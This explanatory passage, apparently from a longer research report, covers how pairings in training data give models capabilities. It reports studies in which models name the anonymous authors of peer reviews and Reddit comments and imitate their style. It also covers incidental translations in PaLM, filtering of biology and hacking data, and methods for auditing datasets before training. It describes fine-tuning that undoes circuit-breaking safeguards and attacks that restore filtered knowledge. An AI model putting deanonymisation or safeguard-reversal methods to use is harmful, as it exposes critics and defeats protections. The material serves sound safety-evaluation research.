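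The largest group was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference that keeps its reviewers anonymous. Hal Daumé III, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this part alone so that nobody else on the team would see the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews. The figure was 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

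These reviews were unsigned and unpublished, so the training data could not have paired them with their authors. The models must have learned about the reviewers from other text, presumably including their signed papers, and applied that knowledge to a different kind of writing.

Identifying a writer is easier with a list of candidates. When Daumé gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. It could not have exceeded 84.1%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gives models five plausible authors and measures how far they can narrow the list. A model that narrows it to two or three people can do harm even if it can't identify the exact author.

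Fable 5.2's confidence scores also predicted fairly well whether its answers were right. On the texts from public sources, about a quarter of its answers had a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 80%. Someone trying to unmask a critic could therefore ignore the low-confidence answers and act on the rest.

Models rarely refused. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's developer interface, and for 323 of the same comments through Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The choice of interface therefore made far more difference than anything in the comments.

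### Topic or style?

A model might name a paper's author by linking the topic to researchers who work on it, without recognising anyone's writing style. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent papers about language technology. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. At least one of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time with keywords and 53% of the time with the title and abstract. When the model was given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right 76% of the time.

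A detailed description of the topic therefore accounts for much of the skill at identifying who wrote a research paper. The remaining difference may not come from style, because a full paper also contains more detail about the research and usually mentions earlier work by the same people. The percentages are also rough, because they come from only 34 papers.

Paraphrasing a text comes closer to removing its style while keeping its content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to recognise, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors again. Accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% on private reviews written by six volunteers. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. Accuracy changed much less on papers and stories. For papers, Opus 5.5 went from 34.7% to 31.4%.

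Style therefore seems to matter a lot for reviews and much less for papers, whose content already narrows the possible authors to a small group. Rewriting protects well-known authors least. For 34 stories, Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the author. It named the author of 32 of these from the original text and, on average, 27.5 from the rewritten versions.

Some writers reveal their identity more directly by citing their own work, as reviewers did in 106 of 1,559 reviews from journals that publish them. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 80% of those 106 reviews, compared with 17% of the rest.

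### Who gets identified?

Desai and colleagues compared Fable 5.2's accuracy with measures of how much each writer had published or how widely they had been read. For Reddit users, who write under usernames, they counted posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year. For fiction writers, they used the number of ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers review books.

| Writers | Correctly named by Fable 5.2 |
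|---|---|
| Reddit users with no recent activity in the forum | 2% |
| Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts and comments | 13% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 | 69% |
| Fiction authors without a Goodreads profile | 4% |
| Fiction authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Fiction authors with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

Piper observed the same thing, on a much smaller scale, about friends who publish little. A Reddit username is a clear example of an incidental pairing. Reddit shows it beside every comment so that people can follow a conversation, which also labels each comment with its author.

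Guessing could explain part of the pattern, but it can't explain most of it. A model that always named the busiest member of a forum would be right more often about busy members. But when the team ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, it was right all five times for 92.7% of the comments by the 39 users it rated most familiar, and a default guess would not cover 39 people.

Some forums were much easier than others, so activity is not the only factor. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a forum about the C++ programming language and 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may include more programming forums in their training data to make their models better at coding. If so, this would also have made the models better at identifying who wrote a comment, a skill the companies had no obvious reason to want.

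The same study also tested whether models could name the AI model that wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by 24 models released in 2026. This difference is harder to explain by fame or talent. Text attributed to the older models had had time to accumulate on the web, while there was hardly any attributed to the newer ones. Opus 5.5 still named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, presumably because newer models write somewhat like their predecessors.

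The link between a name and a writing style also works in reverse. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in that user's style, and the team asked the same model who had written them. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments. It never did so for 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. The only judge was the model that wrote the imitations, so a person might not find them convincing, but the result suggests that a model that can identify a writer may also be able to impersonate them.

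More reasoning helps a model identify people it is less familiar with. Fable 5.2 rated itself only a little familiar with 19 Reddit accounts, and its accuracy on them rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. Its accuracy on very familiar accounts stayed at about 90%. Testing a model only at a low reasoning setting could therefore miss many of the people it can identify at a higher one.

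Models that can search can also identify people without relying on training data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that links pseudonymous accounts to real people or to one another. It summarises what each account reveals, searches for possible matches and ranks them. Its creators doubt that AI companies could block this, because each step looks harmless on its own. Like an agent that locates a photo by reverse image search, such a system can use pairings on the web that the model never saw in training.

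To predict which writers a model could name from its training alone, an auditor would probably start by counting how often each name appears in the data. Desai and colleagues could not inspect Fable 5.2's training data, so they searched Dolma, an open collection of web text and other documents, and counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a major machine-learning conference. The correlation between this count and the share of a reviewer's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly was only 0.31, but that was higher than the correlation for the reviewer's number of published papers (0.13) or citations (0.11).

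Asking the model to rate how familiar it was with each reviewer predicted recognition better than counting names in Dolma. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and for none by people it rated as unknown. But an auditor can collect these ratings only after the model exists. Counts from the model's real training data might predict more than the Dolma counts did, especially if they measured how much text each person had signed instead of how often other people had mentioned the name.

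## What happens when the pairings are counted and removed?

Few researchers have access to a large model's training data. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, had access to the data for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM could translate, although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. The team suspected it had learned from translations that happened to be in its data, so they counted these, then trained smaller models on data without them to see how much of the ability would disappear.

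### Counting accidental translations

PaLM's training data came to 780 billion tokens, half of them from social media conversations and most of the rest from web pages and books. The team divided the text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document, and searched them in stages:

1. A program labelled the language of each token. A passage counted as bilingual if it had at least 10 tokens in a row in English and at least five in a row in one of 44 other languages.
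2. The researchers read 100 of the English-French passages to see what they had found.
3. Another program split the bilingual passages into sentences and turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two sentences in different languages counted as a translation if their lists matched closely enough and they passed some further checks, such as having similar lengths.

The program found that 1.4% of passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair of sentences. There were over 30 million pairs in total, ranging from 6.6 million for French to about 5,300 for Gujarati. The true numbers are higher, because the program could not detect translations shorter than a sentence.

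When a passage contains two languages, the text in one is often unrelated to the text in the other. Of the 100 passages flagged as English-French, 20 contained translations and another 20 contained related material, such as a French quotation in English literary criticism. A further 55 contained neither (some were bibliographies with French titles), and the last five were detection errors. An auditor who assumed that every flagged passage contained a translation would have counted 100 instead of 20.

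The incidental translations were nearly as useful for training a translation system as curated ones. The team trained an ordinary system on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs, and it scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translator's. The same system scored 38.1 after training on an equal number of pairs from a standard collection.

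Briakou and colleagues also found a possible shortcut for auditors. The amount of text in a language correlated at 0.94 with the number of passages with translations across the 44 languages, and counting text by language is much easier than searching for translations. But estimates made this way can be far off for a single language. Korean had seven times as many passages with translations as Serbian, despite having a similar amount of text.

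Inspecting the pairs also showed the team how to elicit better translations from PaLM. Web pages often put the name of the language before a translation, sometimes in English ("French:") and sometimes in the language itself ("Français:"). Researchers usually prompted models with the English name. When the team used the native name instead, PaLM's zero-shot translations out of English improved from 31 to 45 on chrF, another 100-point scale, which compares characters. They improved mainly because PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time, up from 69%. Earlier tests had therefore underestimated how well PaLM could translate.

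### Removing the translations

To test whether the pairs had caused the skill, the team trained small versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 105 billion tokens each. Text with translations made up 0.5% of the training data. The team first replaced this text with other bilingual text to keep the amount of data the same. They then replaced all the bilingual text with text in other languages, and finally replaced all of that text with English.

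The table shows zero-shot BLEU scores for translation into English, averaged over French, German, Spanish and Italian, the languages with the most data. (The paper also gives scores with five examples in the prompt, but two columns of those are identical, which may be an error.)

| Text removed from the training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 24.0 |
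| Translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All text detected as non-English | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations, which made up only 0.5% of the data, lowered the small model's score by 59%. The larger model's score fell by only 8%, so it evidently learned most of the same things in other ways. It may have learned some of them from the bilingual text that replaced the translations, which probably still contained translated phrases.

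For 11 languages with less data, including Russian and Arabic, removing translations lowered the small model's average score from 2.9 to 0.8 and the larger model's from 13.0 to 10.2. The larger model lost a smaller share of its score but slightly more points, so the effect did not shrink on every measure. When the team also removed the rest of the bilingual text, the larger model's average rose to 11.9, although this removal should not have helped. The team seems to have trained only one model for each condition, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

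The most surprising score is the 17.3 from a model whose training data was supposed to be entirely English. Its scores varied widely by language. The model scored 23.1 from French, compared with 29.1 when trained on everything, and 24.6 from Portuguese, which was no worse than with the full data. But its Russian score fell from 20.2 to 7.4, and its Arabic score fell from 8.5 to 0.6. Briakou and colleagues suggest that languages sharing an alphabet with English are easier to connect with it, and that the language detector had probably missed some foreign text.

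### How English is "English" data?

Language detectors miss a lot of non-English text. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) searched six datasets used to train "English" models. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. One of the datasets, C4, was 0.22% non-English, although its makers had used a classifier to filter out other languages.

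If the detector in the PaLM study missed a similar share, the 8-billion-parameter model's "English" data would have contained about 230 million non-English tokens. That is far more than the 10 megabytes of French that gave GPT-2 some ability to translate.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested English models on tasks in more than 50 languages to see whether stray foreign text in the training data affects what models learn. One task was to label each word's part of speech. After some training on this task, the English model RoBERTa was on average only 2.65 percentage points less accurate than a similar model built for many languages. Without that training, RoBERTa tended to do better in languages with more stray text in its data (the correlation was 0.59 for one version and 0.67 for a larger one). A language's similarity to English predicted RoBERTa's scores less well than the amount of stray text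 did.

For T5, the model trained on C4, the correlation with stray text was only 0.13. T5 replaces characters it doesn't recognise with a placeholder, so much of the text in other alphabets never reached it. Among languages in the Latin alphabet, the correlation rose to 0.31. A simple count of foreign text in C4 would therefore have overestimated what T5 could learn.

These are only correlations, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not remove any text and retrain the models. They suggested this as the obvious next step, but doubted that anyone could assemble a large dataset of pure English, since detectors make mistakes and nobody can check that much text by hand. The "English" models in the PaLM study come close to this experiment, though their data probably also contained some non-English text.

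### Does frequency predict accuracy?

Every removal requires training another model. Counting many pairings and comparing the counts with the scores of existing models avoids that expense. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "diving", from 27 tests of image models. They searched five datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs each, and counted the pairs in which the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program found it in the picture.

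They compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of 10 models like CLIP. On average, accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time a concept became ten times as common. If $f$ is the number of pairs showing a concept, then roughly

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model. Suppose that $b$ is 10 points. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 would then add 10 points, but the next 10 points would take another 9,000 pairs, and the 10 after that another 90,000.

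Udandarao and colleagues tested whether common concepts only look easier because the training data contains more near-copies of the test images. They studied models trained on a set of 200 million pairs after the 50 million most similar to the tests were removed. Accuracy was lower, but it still rose with concept frequency in the same way. The pattern also held for models trained on artificial images and captions. They write that concurrent work by Parashar and others, on a dataset of about 2 billion pairs, supports their findings.

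This smooth curve is compatible with the quantization model. If a model needs 50 examples to learn some concepts and 5,000 to learn others, its average performance will rise smoothly even if it learns each concept suddenly. An auditor can therefore use the curve to estimate how well a model will do on a thousand concepts of a certain frequency, but not to predict whether it will learn a particular one.

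Captions can mislead an auditor. Udandarao and colleagues found that the caption and the picture shared no concept in 36% of pairs from a Flickr dataset and 5% of those from LAION-400M, though some of these captions may have described the picture correctly using words outside the list, such as a person's name. They also found that the same concepts tended to be frequent in all of the datasets, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. An auditor who could not see a company's data might therefore learn something from a public dataset, at least about everyday objects. Counts from Dolma were a much poorer guide to which writers Claude Fable 5.2 could name.

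The team also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake. Models were up to 20 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet, but the gap was smaller for more capable models. Among these, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. A shortage of examples seems to hold back stronger models less, as with the Nigerian street scenes that GPT-4o located much better than Llama did.

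### Removing dangerous biology

Some developers remove text to keep a model from learning from it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer can teach such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo that with a little more training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned the dangerous material.

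The team focused on knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods as a substitute for dangerous ones. A language model first listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and a program flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of them. This flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The team trained one model without any of the flagged documents and another with some of them added back in the final stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

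The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team tested them with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so the team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

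The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models regained much less than models with other safeguards, which typically fail within several hundred steps. One of those safeguards, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal numbers when a dangerous topic comes up. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but made no difference to the filtered models. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while circuit breaking had only hidden it.

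The filtered models could still use information supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when each question came with the right summary. An agent with web search could therefore make up for some of what the filter removed, as it can for missing captions or names. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

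The team had less success when they mixed in documents with deliberately wrong biology, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to restore. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

These tests measure knowledge of facts, so they do not show whether a filtered model would be worse at planning an experiment or working out why one had failed. The models were also small, and the team trained the unfiltered one only until it got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right.

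### Removing hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training of a far larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has nearly 3 trillion parameters and started from the same base as the earlier Kimi K3. As Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that additional training steadily improved the model's ability to exploit software flaws. The company traced this to security-related text in the general data for a middle stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

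Moonshot measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained with the pairings left in succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

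The additional training therefore added 57 points, and removing the pairings took away about a sixth of that gain. The removal also doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19%. The unfiltered version had little room left to improve on this test, so harder tasks might show a bigger difference between it and the filtered version.

Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That may be true of the text, but somebody must have chosen the security tasks, so Moonshot removed curated training as well as incidental pairings. Moonshot also did not repeat the base model's pretraining, so the new model could still use whatever it had learned about security at that stage.

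Gaps in training data may also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of such help. This explanation is a guess, and it depends on Kratsios's allegation being true. Even if it is right, the gap did not hold Moonshot back for long, because its next model did far better with the security material removed.

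### Why did one removal work better?

The filtered biology models fell to chance on one test, while Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability. A likely reason is that the biology tests required knowledge of facts, while the hacking test required a skill. A model can't work out from general biology how a virus mutated in a particular experiment, so that result has to be in its training data. Exploiting a software flaw depends more on general abilities, such as reading code and working out why a program fails. A model can learn these from ordinary programming data, which Moonshot had to keep for the model to be useful.

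Removing text $X$ from the training data reduces the model's information about an answer $Y$ by $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ bits, the conditional mutual information given the remaining text $Z$. This is nearly all the information there was if the answer is an obscure fact, but very little if it depends on a skill the model can also learn from ordinary programming text.

The PaLM study fits this explanation. Portuguese shares an alphabet and many word roots with English, so a model could still learn something about Portuguese from the remaining text. Arabic shares far less with English, and without Arabic text the model could hardly translate it.

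However, the two experiments also used different tests. Moonshot gave its model the source code and a hint. This is closer to the biology test that came with summaries, on which the filtered models also did well. Moonshot's model was also about 400 times larger and had already been through pretraining. Any of these differences could account for part of the result.

A developer could separate them by removing security material from the start of pretraining, then testing the model both on facts about known flaws and on exploiting new ones. If the difference between facts and skills is what matters, the model should do very badly on the facts and only a little worse than usual at exploiting new flaws.

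### What does this mean for a forecast?

In the PaLM study, the 1-billion-parameter model kept 41% of its translation score when translations were removed from its training data. An auditor who had seen only that result might expect the 8-billion-parameter model to keep the same share of its score of 24.0, or about 9.8. It actually scored 22.2. Forecasts based on small-scale trials can therefore greatly overstate how much a large model needs a pairing.

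An auditor learns more from finding many pairings than from finding few. A model trained on a dataset with millions of translations will probably learn to translate. Removing them may prevent a small model from learning to translate, but a larger one might still learn.

Filters also have to improve as datasets grow. In the quantization model, a dataset of $D$ examples contains $D\times p$ that teach a skill, and the model needs at least $\tau$ of them. A filter that misses a fraction $m$ of these examples prevents the skill only if

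$$m\times D\times p<\tau$$

and nothing else in the data teaches it. A filter that catches 99% of a million relevant documents leaves 10,000. If the dataset grows tenfold, the same filter leaves 100,000. The PaLM study suggests that larger models may also need fewer examples, which would make $\tau$ smaller.

Obscure facts are much easier to filter out than skills with many sources. If a fact appears in only five documents and the filter has a 99% chance of catching each one, it will catch all five about 95% of the time. An auditor can therefore be more confident that a filtered model lacks a rare fact than that it lacks such a skill.

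The evidence on scale comes mainly from two sizes of one model, too few to show how the effect of translations changes with size. Briakou and colleagues suggested measuring the effect at more sizes. They did not train a full-size PaLM without translations, so it is still unknown how much of the full-size model's translation skill came from the 30 million pairs.

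## Can the value of a pairing be measured before training?

The PaLM experiment measured the value of translations by training models without them. An auditor needs to estimate that value before the main training run, either by calculating it from the data or by training much smaller models and extrapolating.

### Scoring a signal from the data

Hangfeng He and colleagues proposed a score called PABI, short for "PAC-Bayesian informativeness" after the branch of learning theory behind it. It starts with every rule a learner could adopt for a task, such as every way of assigning countries to photographs, and treats them all as equally likely before the learner has any information. A signal such as a set of captions makes some rules more likely than others, and PABI measures how far this moves the learner towards the right one.

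Let $\pi_0$ be the probabilities of the rules at the start, $\tilde\pi_0$ the probabilities after the signal, and $\pi^*$ a distribution that gives the right rule all the probability. Then

$$\text{PABI}=\sqrt{1-\frac{D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi_0)}{D(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)}}$$

where $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the number of extra bits it costs to predict with $q$ when $p$ is true. A useless signal scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Nobody knows the right rule in advance, so in practice He and colleagues use the drop in entropy:

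$$\text{PABI}\approx\sqrt{1-\frac{H(\tilde\pi_0)}{H(\pi_0)}}$$

Suppose photographs come from 200 equally common countries, so the uncertainty about each photograph's country starts at 7.64 bits. If 80% of the captions give the right country and the rest give no location, an average of 1.53 bits remains and PABI is 0.89. If the other 20% instead give a wrong country at random, 2.25 bits remain and PABI is 0.84. If every caption is correct but gives only a region of ten countries, 3.32 bits remain and PABI is 0.75. An auditor can therefore compare missing, wrong and vague captions without training a model.

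He and colleagues tested PABI mainly on the task of finding names of people, places and other things in text. Their program scored 38 out of 100 when trained on a small set of correct labels, and 61 when they added about nine times as many labels. They then damaged the added labels in various ways and measured how much of the 23-point gain remained. The correlation between PABI and the remaining gain was 0.92.

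They also used PABI to predict which other datasets would help a program find people's names in tweets or answer questions about a passage. The correlations were between 0.96 and 1.00, but were based on only three datasets for the tweets and five for the questions. Counting shared vocabulary, a simpler method, gave negative correlations.

For an auditor, the main limitation is that PABI needs a known task and some correct answers to compare the signal with. When the signal came from another dataset, He and colleagues also had to train a model on that dataset to estimate the score. They describe how PABI could apply to speech and images paired with text, but tested it only on text. The score also assumes that the learner can use the signal.

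### Counting only what a model can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost worthless to anyone else.

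Usable information measures how much an input helps a particular family of predictors, $\mathcal V$, such as all networks of a certain size and design. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that a predictor $f$ gives to answer $y$ after seeing $x$. The lowest average loss within the family is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \text{average of}\ \log_2\frac{1}{f[x](y)}$$

and the usable information is the reduction from the lowest loss that the family can reach without the input:

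$$\text{usable information}=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

This equals mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, but it can be much lower for a limited family. In the earlier puzzle with three hidden positions, the mutual information is 1 bit, but a predictor that can only add up a weighted score for each position gets 0 usable bits.

Usable information also differs from mutual information in two ways that matter to an auditor. It is directional, so a face may help a model predict a voice more than the voice helps it predict the face. Processing can also increase it, as decryption does. For example, a network that turns a photograph into a list of facial features adds no mutual information, but it may greatly increase the information that a simple predictor can use.

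Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure for images and sound. The batch size caps contrastive estimates of mutual information. To estimate usable information, an auditor can train a small network, called a probe, to predict $Y$ from $X$, train another to predict $Y$ without $X$, and compare their losses on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove that this estimate becomes reliable with enough examples, provided the family of predictors is not too complex.

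*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the method also works for single examples. The result for one example can be negative. For instance, a photograph of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas would make most predictors worse at naming the country.

The auditor still has to choose the probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that data can completely determine an answer yet be of little use to a linear predictor, which only adds up weighted inputs. A large model may therefore use information that a small probe cannot. A high probe reading is good evidence that a model could learn the skill, but a low reading is weak evidence that it could not.

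### Do small models predict large ones?

A proxy model is a small, cheap model that researchers train to estimate how a large one will perform. To measure the value of a pairing, they could train several proxy models on data containing different amounts, or doses, of it. They could then plot test scores against dose and extrapolate the resulting dose curve to the full dataset and a full-sized model.

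Most published tests of proxy models address the easier question of which of two datasets will produce the better large model. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Results from the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better dataset for the largest size in about 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Small models' results were useful for predicting scores on easy science questions but almost useless for BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

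Researchers can learn more from small models by measuring the probabilities they give to answers than by marking the answers right or wrong. A model that fails every question may still give the right answer a higher probability after training on one dataset than on another. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues got more than 80% of comparisons right on several tests, including two of programming, using 0.01% of the large model's computing power. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each next word in expert solutions. This method ranked the same 25 datasets as accurately as ordinary testing of small models, with about one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

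These comparisons can depend on training settings unrelated to the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slight change in the learning rate (how much a model changes at each training step) could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Using a very low learning rate for the small models largely fixed this. Rankings of 23 datasets by models with 125 million and 1 billion parameters then correlated above 0.95. But the rankings were based on average prediction error on general text, which is a poor measure of any particular skill.

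Predicting an actual task score is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, or showed no clear trend. Average prediction error is much easier to predict. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a formula fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters predicted this error fairly well for models up to 20 times larger.

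An auditor running a dose trial has to test the skill directly rather than infer it from a forecast of the average error. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar skills when they have the same average error, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) warn in *Small-Scale Experiments* that this relationship no longer holds when the data changes, and a dose trial changes the data by design.

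Forecasts also depend on how close the smaller models are in scale to the target model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts on one benchmark were useful only when they included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found that the smallest models gave noisy results on reasoning tasks, and that these results sometimes pointed in the wrong direction.

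### When the dose curve is flat

A threshold is the most serious problem for a dose curve. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed short biographies of invented people into ordinary web text, then tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of its training data, but got about 80% of the facts right at 40%. A researcher who had tried only the lower doses would have seen a flat curve and forecast that the model would never learn the facts.

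Longer training barely helped. At a dose of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. So reaching a minimum number of examples, as in the quantization model, is not always enough, because for a small model their share of the training data can matter too.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model reduces its loss most by storing whatever is most useful per unit of capacity, and common patterns in web text are more useful than rare facts. A larger model has room left over after learning the common patterns, so it can learn rarer facts. They derive a threshold for how frequent a fact must be:

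$$f_{\text{min}}\propto\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where $M$ is the size of the model and $\alpha$ describes how quickly its error on web text falls with size. The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Three families of existing models showed a similar pattern for facts from Wikipedia, using page views as a rough measure of frequency.

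The threshold applies to each fact separately, so the total amount of data can be a misleading measure. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies but kept biographies at the same share of the training data, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%, because each remaining person appeared twice as often. Similarly, a model trained on 100 hours of video of one presenter could memorise that voice more easily than a model trained on an hour each of 100 people could memorise any of theirs. The second model would probably learn more about how faces and voices relate in general, though.

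One way round a flat curve is to make the test easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models hints, such as part of a worked solution, until even small ones could answer some questions. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help acted much like extra size. Apart from a minimum score, their formula is an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy}=L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

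Here $C$ is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, $H$ is the amount of help, and the other letters are constants fitted to the small models' scores. Setting $H$ to zero gives a forecast for a large model without help.

In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues used small models to forecast how a model trained with at least 1,000 times more computation would do on school maths problems. That model got 25.9% right. The forecast with hints was within 3 points of that, while the forecast without them was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. They mention anticipating dangerous capabilities as one use for such forecasts. However, they varied the size of the models and the amount of help, but not how much of any pairing the training data contained.

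*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learns from other models' training records to forecast a new model's scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. But the network needs the new model's scores from early in training, so it could only update an audit after the training run had started.

### A data audit, step by step

Together, these methods suggest a procedure for an audit:

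1. List the kinds of information in the dataset, such as faces, voices, names, places and program code.
2. Count which kinds occur together, in the form in which they will reach the model. Check a sample by hand, and count how many different people or places the examples cover.
3. For each frequent pairing, train a small probe and estimate the usable information in both directions.
4. Look for bridges between kinds of information that never occur together.
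5. For the pairings that could lead to a sensitive capability, train proxy models of several sizes on several doses. Test the skill itself, including easier versions of the test.
6. State a probability that the finished model will pass a named test. Write down the pass mark, and whether testers may give the model tools or extra training.

Running the steps in this order saves money, because the early steps are cheap and reduce the number of pairings that need dose trials. In the bridge step, two weak probe readings do not prove that the bridge between them is weak, because the earlier limit on what a bridge can carry applies to mutual information, and processing can create usable information.

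### A worked example with faces and voices

Suppose a company plans to train a model with about 100 billion parameters on 500,000 hours of video, a billion captioned images and a large collection of podcasts. An auditor wants to know whether the model will be able to match faces to voices. The numbers in this example are illustrative unless a source is named.

The auditor chooses two tests. Each gives the model a photograph and 20 voice recordings of people of the same sex and similar age and accent, one of whom is the person in the photograph. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The stranger test uses people who are not in the training data, and the model passes if it is right at least 15% of the time. The presenter test uses people with more than ten hours of footage in the data, and the model must be right at least 50% of the time to pass.

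In the listing step, a classifier sorts the captions by what they mention. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labelled 23.6 billion web documents in about 90,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip). At that rate, a billion captions would take about 4,000 GPU-hours.

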